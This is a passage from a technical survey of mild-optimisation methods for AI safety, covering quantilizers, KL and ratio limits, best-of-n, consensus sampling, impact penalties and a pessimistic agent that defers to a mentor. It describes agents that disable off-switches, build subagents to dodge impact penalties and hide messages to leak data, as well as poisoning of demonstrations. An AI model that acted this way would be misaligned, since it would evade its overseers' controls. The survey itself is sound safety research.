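| Mountain Car | 901 | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | stay up and move forward | leaned forward and fell over |
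| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy only the runs with the highest proxy reward. The share they copied ranged from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared them with a network that copied all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

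In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of the true aim than the optimiser did. In Hopper, where forward lean was correlated with better human runs, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger $q$ barely improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory predicted a different pattern. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three with a limit on hidden benefits. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and a network that learns from a sample of runs only approximates one. The top 1% of the data is about 38 runs for Hopper but only about 4 for Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. The experiments are stronger evidence that optimising these proxies was a bad idea than that quantilizing beats copying people.

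### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single choice, and over repeated choices the factors can multiply. Suppose an agent plays two games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base picks numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with $q = 1/8$ always names two numbers above 0.875. The base does that once in 64 tries, so if only such pairs cause the hidden harm, the agent does 64 times the ordinary harm. If it quantilizes the pair as one choice with the same $q$, it picks among pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and does at most 8 times the ordinary harm. With twenty separate choices at $q = 0.1$, the factor could reach $10^{20}$.

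If the harms from separate decisions add up, the total stays within $1/q$ times the ordinary amount, however many decisions there are. Taylor gave an example where the harms don't add up this way. A program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. Each trade is ordinary, and none is more than twice as likely as under a coin toss. Yet the sequence could form a dangerous program, which coin tosses would almost certainly never produce.

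An agent that chooses one whole plan at the start avoids the multiplication, but it is selective only once. It picks from the best tenth of complete trading histories, which improves results much less than picking from the best tenth of trades every minute.

Vanessa Kosoy worked out an intermediate version in 2018 for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. The hidden harm now depends on which situations the agent visits, and it adds up over time. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$, with later time counting for less, $\sigma$ is the base policy and $\eta$ is the most hidden harm that the base does on average, the agent maximises

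$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy reward}] - \eta \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\sigma(s)}$$

For example, suppose a trusted cleaner spends 80% of the time in the hallway, 19% in the kitchen and 1% in the server room. A robot that divides its time 60%, 30% and 10% has ratios to the cleaner's time of 0.75, about 1.6 and 10. The largest ratio sets the worst-case penalty, which is $10\eta$. If the robot instead doubled the cleaner's time in the kitchen, taking the extra time from the hallway, the penalty would be only $2\eta$.

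Kosoy proved that some best policy depends only on the current situation, though it may have to randomise, and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Quantilizing over many steps is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The assumption about harm still matters, so in the share-trading example the description of the situation would have to include the other computer's file.

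### Which behaviour counts as ordinary

How useful and safe a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. One objection concerns a base distribution of random instructions. Most random motor commands leave a robot twitching on the floor, so $q$ must be tiny for a quantilizer to do anything useful. But a strategy that takes 20 bits to write down turns up about once in every $2^{20}$, or about one million, random strings. When $q$ is small enough for the quantilizer to find useful strategies, the top fraction also includes short, high-scoring and dangerous ones, such as writing a small program that seizes other computers. In general, a $q$-quantilizer over random instructions does about as well as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, give or take a constant.

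The usual reply is to use human actions as the base distribution. Suppose people steering a robot by remote control manage to make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts succeeds every time, provided the proxy scores successful attempts above failed ones. It is equivalent to an optimiser with two bits of output, and if people do something catastrophic once in a billion attempts, it does so at most four times in a billion. The objection therefore rules out random base distributions but not human ones, at least for tasks that people can already do.

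Harder tasks need a smaller $q$. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that applies best-of-$n$ to a language model trained on human text. A $q$ of one in a thousand needs about a thousand draws and gives only ten bits of selection. Jermyn argues that selection makes the system both more useful and more dangerous because brilliant research and catastrophe are both rare under the base distribution. The rare answers might come from the model playing the part of a deceptive AI. A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than optimisers, but need not be safer than the model they sample from. The commenter worried less about the selection than about the training data being unsafe.

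That second worry seems more serious, because the harm need not be rare. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small departure from the base can concentrate on an exploit that is already common. If 5% of human runs cheat and cheating earns the highest proxy reward, a 0.05-quantilizer cheats every time. An attacker could use this by contributing 1% of the demonstrations, all with very high proxy rewards. A 0.01-quantilizer would then imitate only the attacker.

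Optimising mildly has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information is available, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on present performance. The result doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or the right limit.

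It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer that plans for itself instead of filtering samples. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Ratio caps and KL limits

Developers of language models already use a KL penalty to keep a trained model near its starting point. This penalty resembles a quantilizer's cap but permits very different behaviour. Capping probability ratios at $1/q$ also keeps the KL divergence at or below $\ln(1/q)$, but limiting the KL divergence puts no useful cap on the ratios. The divergence is an average of their logarithms, and a rare action hardly affects that average even if its ratio is large.

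Suppose the base takes some action once in a million times and a policy takes it 1% of the time. The policy is 10,000 times as likely to take the action, but its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.08 nats. If only that action has a hidden cost, the average hidden cost rises 10,000-fold. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a $q$ of about 0.92 and can raise the average hidden cost by at most 9%.

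*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxy rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential.

For any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, by taking actions with enormous scores slightly more often. If those scores come from errors in the proxy, the policy is no more useful than the base. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty does work, and relaxing it improves the policy without limit.

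Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso then examined two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that get undeservedly high scores from one of the models. Using the best of these 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is too small a gain to justify the divergence. However, they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true value, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

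Heavy-tailed errors can still be a problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions above a score threshold. When independent errors have much heavier tails than true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to that of the base distribution. A very selective quantilizer would then lose its tight bound on hidden costs without gaining any true value on average.

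There is also a measure in between, the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of $\pi(a)/p(a)$ under the agent's own policy. A limit on this average is the right protection if the proxy's error has a limited average square under the base. The three measures can be compared by the largest hidden cost that each allows an imagined opponent to put on a single action, with the budget or penalty weight set to 1:

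| How often the base takes the action | KL penalty | Chi-squared limit | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| once in 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | 1,000 |
| once in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A ratio cap makes sense if rare actions may be catastrophic, but it gives up improvements for no reason if the proxy's errors on those actions are only moderately large.

Best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, since an answer has to be drawn before it can be chosen. A $1/n$-quantilizer has the same cap but scores higher on the proxy. On average, best-of-10 lands at about the 91st percentile and a 0.1-quantilizer at the 95th. But a good policy may need to make a few answers very much more likely than the model does, even while the average ratio between the two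 probabilities stays small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases best-of-$n$ can't reach the best possible guarantee with any $n$.

Their alternative gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(a) = p(a)\,\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(a) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer above its cut by the same factor, whereas this rule uses a larger factor for higher scores. Huang and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant, when $\beta$ is well chosen, and that drawing more samples doesn't undermine that guarantee. On school maths problems, best-of-$n$ became less accurate as $n$ grew, while their method levelled off.

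Other recent work also avoids relying entirely on the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to tune how strongly the selection depends on the proxy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that robot controllers, too, pick overrated actions more often as the number of candidates grows, and tests spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions.

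For tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared limit to the situations a policy visits, much as Kosoy did with the ratio cap. The paper proves that doing so can improve the unknown true reward, and in its experiments the chi-squared version often did better than a KL version. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to an explicit worst case, training the policy against the worst of the rewards that correlate well enough with the proxy.

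### When no single base is trustworthy

A quantilizer's designers have to trust its base distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) assumes a safe starting policy and limits how much more likely each new policy can be to take an action than the starting policy. It proves that risk stays within the chosen level from one round of improvement to the next.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes instead that some of several models are safe, without knowing which. Like the exact sampler in PEPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, its algorithm draws an answer from one model and may reject it if other models give it a low probability. The chance of acceptance is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give the answer, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it, where $s$ is the number of models assumed safe.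 After $R$ rejections, the algorithm abstains.

The chance of a harmful answer is then at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, so $R$ has the same role as $1/q$. If two of three models each produce harmful code once in a million answers and $R$ is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. The method does not maximise a proxy, so it makes answers safer but does not otherwise improve them.

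As with PEPO, rejections are more common when the models overlap little. If each round has a 30% chance of accepting an answer, ten rounds all fail about 3% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all fail about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. A malicious model that hides messages in its answers can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when $R$ is 10, but over a thousand answers that could add up to about 3,500 bits. If the designers assume only one safe model, the safety bound still holds, but a single hostile model can force the system to abstain every time.

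## Impact measures: penalising change to the surroundings

An impact measure penalises the difference between the world after an action and the world that would have come about otherwise. The aim is to prevent side effects, meaning changes that the reward function neither rewards nor penalises. Unlike a quantilizer, which stays close to what people ordinarily do, an impact measure doesn't require a record of behaviour that its designers trust.

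Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly and finds a vase in its way. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the agent walks through it. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A flat ban on irreversible acts would be too strict, because an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A penalty allows the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough:

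$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \cdot d(\text{actual state},\ \text{baseline state})$$

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the design into three choices: the baseline, the measure of deviation $d$, and the weight $\lambda$. The uncertainty here is about how much the designers care about things they never mentioned, and the usual fallback is to do nothing.

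### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version for very powerful systems. Their agent maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the utility of the task, $R$ the impact and $\mu$ the weight. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that success at the task can't pay for unlimited impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that world possible, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

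Any action moves some atoms, so a comparison of exact states would make every action high-impact. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ means that the signal got through, the impact is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

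The formula compares probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI gives a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this swings a very close election. The choice of breakfast hardly changed the probability of either result, so it counts as low-impact.

Another of their definitions is explicitly worst-case. It uses a large set of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about, and sets $R$ to the biggest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any of them.

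A useful list of variables for measuring impact has to reflect what people value, which is part of what the designers had hoped not to write down. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI that notices its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

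### Baselines and offsetting

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent cause harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

Comparing with a world where the agent never acted prevents this interference but causes a different problem. In another of their worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour researchers call offsetting.

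*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes the incentive to undo a rescue. At each step, the penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

However, this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would lead to the same result. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction, both after the action and without it, and compare the outcomes.

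Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which would let the wind knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with simulated inaction penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it. They suggest using a causal model of the task, so that the agent may undo the steps it took but not the results it was asked to achieve.

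### Counting the states that remain reachable

The simplest measure of deviation asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. They first define how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

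where $N$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is at most 1. The penalty for being in state $x$ when the baseline is $b$ is the average loss of reachability over all states $S$:

$$d(x, b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big\{0,\ \text{reach}(b, y) - \text{reach}(x, y)\big\}$$

Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that starts with three whole vases can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two and 0.875 for breaking all three. It grows with each broken vase, but each adds half as much as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases, breaking the last few would add almost nothing. Giving some states more weight than others, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as future work, could correct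 this.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued only that goal. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

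For example, suppose an action earns a task reward of 1, and two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 after inaction. The action cuts one to 4 and leaves the other unchanged. Dividing the total change of 6 by the total after inaction, 20, gives a scaled penalty of 0.3. Doing nothing earns 0 with no penalty, so the agent acts only if $\lambda$ is below about 3.3. If the action instead ended the episode, both goals would drop to zero, the scaled penalty would be 1, and the agent would act only if $\lambda$ were below 1.

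The penalty is small for actions that the agent can easily undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved that if the agent can travel between two states, in either direction, within $k$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable value of any goal differs between the two states by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$ and $k = 5$, the bound is 4.7 out of a possible 33.3.

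Whoever supplies the auxiliary goals can manipulate the penalty. Adding a goal worth 1,000 that the action doesn't affect would cut the penalty in the example from 0.3 to about 0.006, and the agent would take the action for any $\lambda$ below 170. If the action made the added goal unachievable, the penalty would rise to nearly 1.

### The penalty as a worst case

The same penalty comes out of a worst case over what the designers want. Suppose the true value of an action is its task reward plus a weighted sum of the auxiliary values, where each weight $w_i$ is unknown but lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The worst-case gain from taking action $a$ instead of doing nothing is

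$$
\begin{aligned}
&\min_{w}\Big\{ r(a) - r(\varnothing) + \sum_i w_i\,\big(Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big)\Big\} \\
&= r(a) - r(\varnothing) + \sum_i \min_{|w_i| \le \lambda} w_i\,\big(Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big) \\
&= r(a) - r(\varnothing) - \lambda \sum_i \big|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big|
\end{aligned}
$$

Since $r(\varnothing)$ is the same for every action, maximising this is equivalent to maximising task reward minus the unscaled penalty. Scaling the penalty narrows each weight's range to $\lambda$ divided by the total after inaction. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 3.3 allows weights of up to about 0.17, and losing 6 points on a goal with that weight cancels the task reward of 1. This fits Turner and colleagues' remark that $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think the task reward might be.

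If the weights can't be negative, the same steps give a penalty on losses only, as in relative reachability. Negative weights allow for the possibility that the designers might not want the agent to become better at a goal, so the measure penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues had a practical reason to penalise gains. An agent that expects people to shut it down can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the off-switch increases its abilities relative to the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing this.

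The derivation covers a single step. Over many steps, the penalty and the worst case come apart:

- The penalty lets the imagined opponent choose new weights at every step, although the designers' real goals presumably stay the same. If one action lowers a goal's value by 5 and the next restores it, the net effect is zero for any fixed weight, but the agent pays a penalty of $10\lambda$.
- Each $Q_i$ assumes that the agent will drop its task and pursue goal $i$. In fact it carries on with the task. The penalty therefore protects what the designers could still get by giving the agent a new goal, and not what they will get if they leave it alone.
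- The baseline moves with the agent, so damage from earlier steps becomes part of what counts as normal. A worst case over whole policies would compare complete futures.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method in five grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. By default they used 30 random auxiliary goals. Most of the agents could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and this table shows which of them avoided the problem:

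| Agent | Crate stuck in a corner | Person bumped into | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back on belt | Pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, without looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
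| Penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

In the crate world, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary ones also protects the designers' real goal. If so, the penalty can help even when the true reward lies outside the plausible set.

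Krakovna and colleagues compared several measures in test worlds they had designed, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in every world where the researchers tried it. But these results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty weight by its score on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see, and anyone who could measure those preferences in real use would hardly need an impact penalty.

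SafeLife was a much harder test. It is a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and small disturbances can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built it, called side effects a large and unsolved problem in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The agent has to build or remove certain patterns, and its reward ignores the fragile green patterns nearby. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal: a neural network compressed each view of the game to one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

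| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn, which would explain the higher rewards. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which counted cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

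These agents still did plenty of damage, even though the researchers tested them on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. They normally raised $\lambda$ gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

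### When inaction is dangerous or every action is large

A penalty relative to inaction makes sense only if inaction is safe. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driving agent does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The crash also distorts the penalty for other effects. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point means leaving the road. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would need a different safe baseline for every kind of task.

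Simulating inaction causes a similar problem. An agent that considers jumping has to assume that it will do nothing afterwards, so it can't take into account that it would prepare to land.

In chaotic surroundings, any action soon leads to a world very different from the baseline. The agent therefore does nothing unless $\lambda$ is small, like the robot that froze in a crowd. If $\lambda$ is small enough for it to act, the penalty may fail to distinguish real harm from changes in the weather. A more accurate physics model makes this problem worse because the agent can foresee more of the differences. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities, which might help, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did so in practice.

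Even a perfect measure of how much an agent changes its surroundings does not show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one permits the toxic reaction. The agent could ask its designers which effects they object to, provided they have time to answer.

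### An agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong later objected that an agent could avoid a penalty that measures what it can do itself by building a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. His *Appendix*, an online post, describes a robot that has to press a button at the far end of a long corridor. Devices along the wall would permanently let it teleport. The auxiliary goal is to reach another button, which it can reach only by teleporting. Moving towards a device makes that goal easier and moving away makes it harder, so if the penalty has a large enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest device.

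Now suppose there are parts nearby from which the robot can build a second robot. While building it, the first robot stays two moves from a device, so its own abilities don't change and it receives no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, which is not penalised under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks to a device, gains the power to teleport and presses the button.

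In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong works through the other baselines. Simulating several steps of inaction leaves the second robot under some restrictions. So does the never-acted baseline, which still stops the original agent from becoming weaker but mostly fails to stop the pair from becoming more powerful. The agent can also get around the penalty without a helper. A robot that would be penalised for going near a forbidden button can disable its own steering so that it can't press the button, then roll straight past. This turns the penalty on being able to press the button into a weaker rule against pressing it.

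One commenter on the *Appendix* called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but expected it to be solvable. The commenter thought that the penalty defines power wrongly and that fixing the definition should be easier than specifying human values. Another argued that building a machine that could weaken the first agent should itself carry a large penalty, unless the weakening were reversible. A reply said that the second agent needs to be constrained only on its first action.

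Naiff and Goel accept the objection and add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a machine. Measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, are less vulnerable to this because they count a change no matter who makes it. The worst-case derivation leaves this gap because its values $Q_i$ measure only what the original agent could achieve. The opponent may choose any weights in the range, but it can apply them only to changes in those values.

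### Adjusting the weight from experience

Designers could start with a very large penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be tiny or may not exist, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing serious harm.

Conformal decision theory adjusts the weight while the agent is in use. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, assume that after each decision the agent observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and that the designers choose a tolerable average loss $\varepsilon$. If a larger weight means more caution, the rule is

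$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \varepsilon)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless decisions cancel one loss. Adding up the changes over $t$ decisions and rearranging gives

$$\text{average loss} = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta\, t}$$

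The average therefore approaches the target, or falls below it, as long as the weight can't grow without limit. To rule that out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that some weight $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is cautious enough: if the weight stays at or above it for $K$ decisions, the average loss over those decisions is at most $\varepsilon$. The weight then never exceeds $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + K\eta$, provided it doesn't start too high, and

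$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + K}{t}$$

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But if the cautious option is to do nothing, inaction must be safe enough, which rules out cases like the car on the motorway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied the method to a penalty modelled on attainable utility and found that violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

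A limit on average loss is suitable when people can absorb the individual losses. In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the method adjusts the belt's speed. The method kept failed grasps within the 5% target, and the robot picked about as many items as it did with a controller that was given the right speed in advance.

The guarantee is weak for irreversible losses. With the numbers above, a starting weight of 0, $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 2$ and $K = 1$, it permits up to 26 full losses in the first 100 decisions and 71 in the first 1,000. A catastrophe counts as at most one of these losses, and the weight rises only after it has happened. Each harmless decision lowers the weight, so a long safe period makes the agent less cautious until a loss occurs.

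Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with a target average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With the slowest adjustment, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With faster adjustment, it avoided collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds, while a robot with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived.

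The method also relies on honest reports of losses. Someone who invents losses can raise the weight until the agent does nothing, and someone who hides them can lower it until the penalty has no effect.

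## A worst-case Bayesian agent that defers to a mentor

A penalty weight that rises only after a loss can't prevent the first catastrophe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid causing a disaster even once, without anyone having to describe the disaster beforehand. The agent is a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. It can ask a mentor, which is either a person or a known-safe policy, to choose an action.

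A simpler agent could take only actions it had seen the mentor take in the same situation. But in a complex world the same situation rarely comes up twice, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite and can include every model a computer program could simulate. Each model has a prior weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, meaning that the true world is on the list.

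At every step, the agent takes its models in order of probability until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$. These models are the plausible set, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across them. Suppose it has four models and two policies, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Weight | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
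| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 5% | 0.4 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent keeps A and B and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. With $\beta = 0.9$, it must also keep C, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0.1. The agent then takes the usual route, although the shortcut has the higher average (0.75 against 0.58).

An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so the mentor has to do the exploring. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current probabilities. It then works out $X$, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. If $Y$ is the best worst-case value the agent can get by acting for itself, it defers when

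$$X > Y + Z \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y = 0$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. If $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent defers 15% of the time.

The second condition covers cases where every option might be worthless. Designers must keep all actual rewards above some small positive number, so that the agent considers a reward of zero possible but never receives one. Otherwise the agent might defer to the mentor forever.

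### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring goes to zero. If the agent kept expecting clearly more value from the mentor's policy than from its own, it would keep deferring and would see what the mentor's actions led to. The models in its plausible set would then come to predict the results of those actions correctly, so the worst-case value of acting like the mentor would rise to its true value. The agent could then get that value by itself and would have less reason to defer.

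Neither result specifies a time by which it must hold. Cohen and Hutter note that total losses cannot be bounded in completely general worlds, because some contain traps, where one wrong move does permanent damage and nothing beforehand reveals which move it is. Later work on agents that ask for help obtains finite bounds by assuming more about the world or the mentor.

### Never the first to cause an event

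The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a computer could recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards without too much computation. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never takes an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time, so $E$ happens only if the mentor causes it first. Designers need a rough upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise $E$, but they don't need to define $E$. Cohen's forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

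The proof uses a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero for ever.

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make identical predictions, so the evidence never favours one over the other and the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
2. The weight of the true model seldom falls far. The probability that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, for the same reason that a gambler at a fair table has at most a 1% chance of turning one dollar into a hundred.
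3. The weight of $\mu_E$ therefore also stays above a hundredth of its starting value, with probability at least 99%.
4. The models outside the plausible set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ weighs more than that, it must be inside.
5. Any policy that starts by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks an option with a better worst case or, if there isn't one, defers.

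Writing $w(\mu_E)$ for the starting weight, the general bound is

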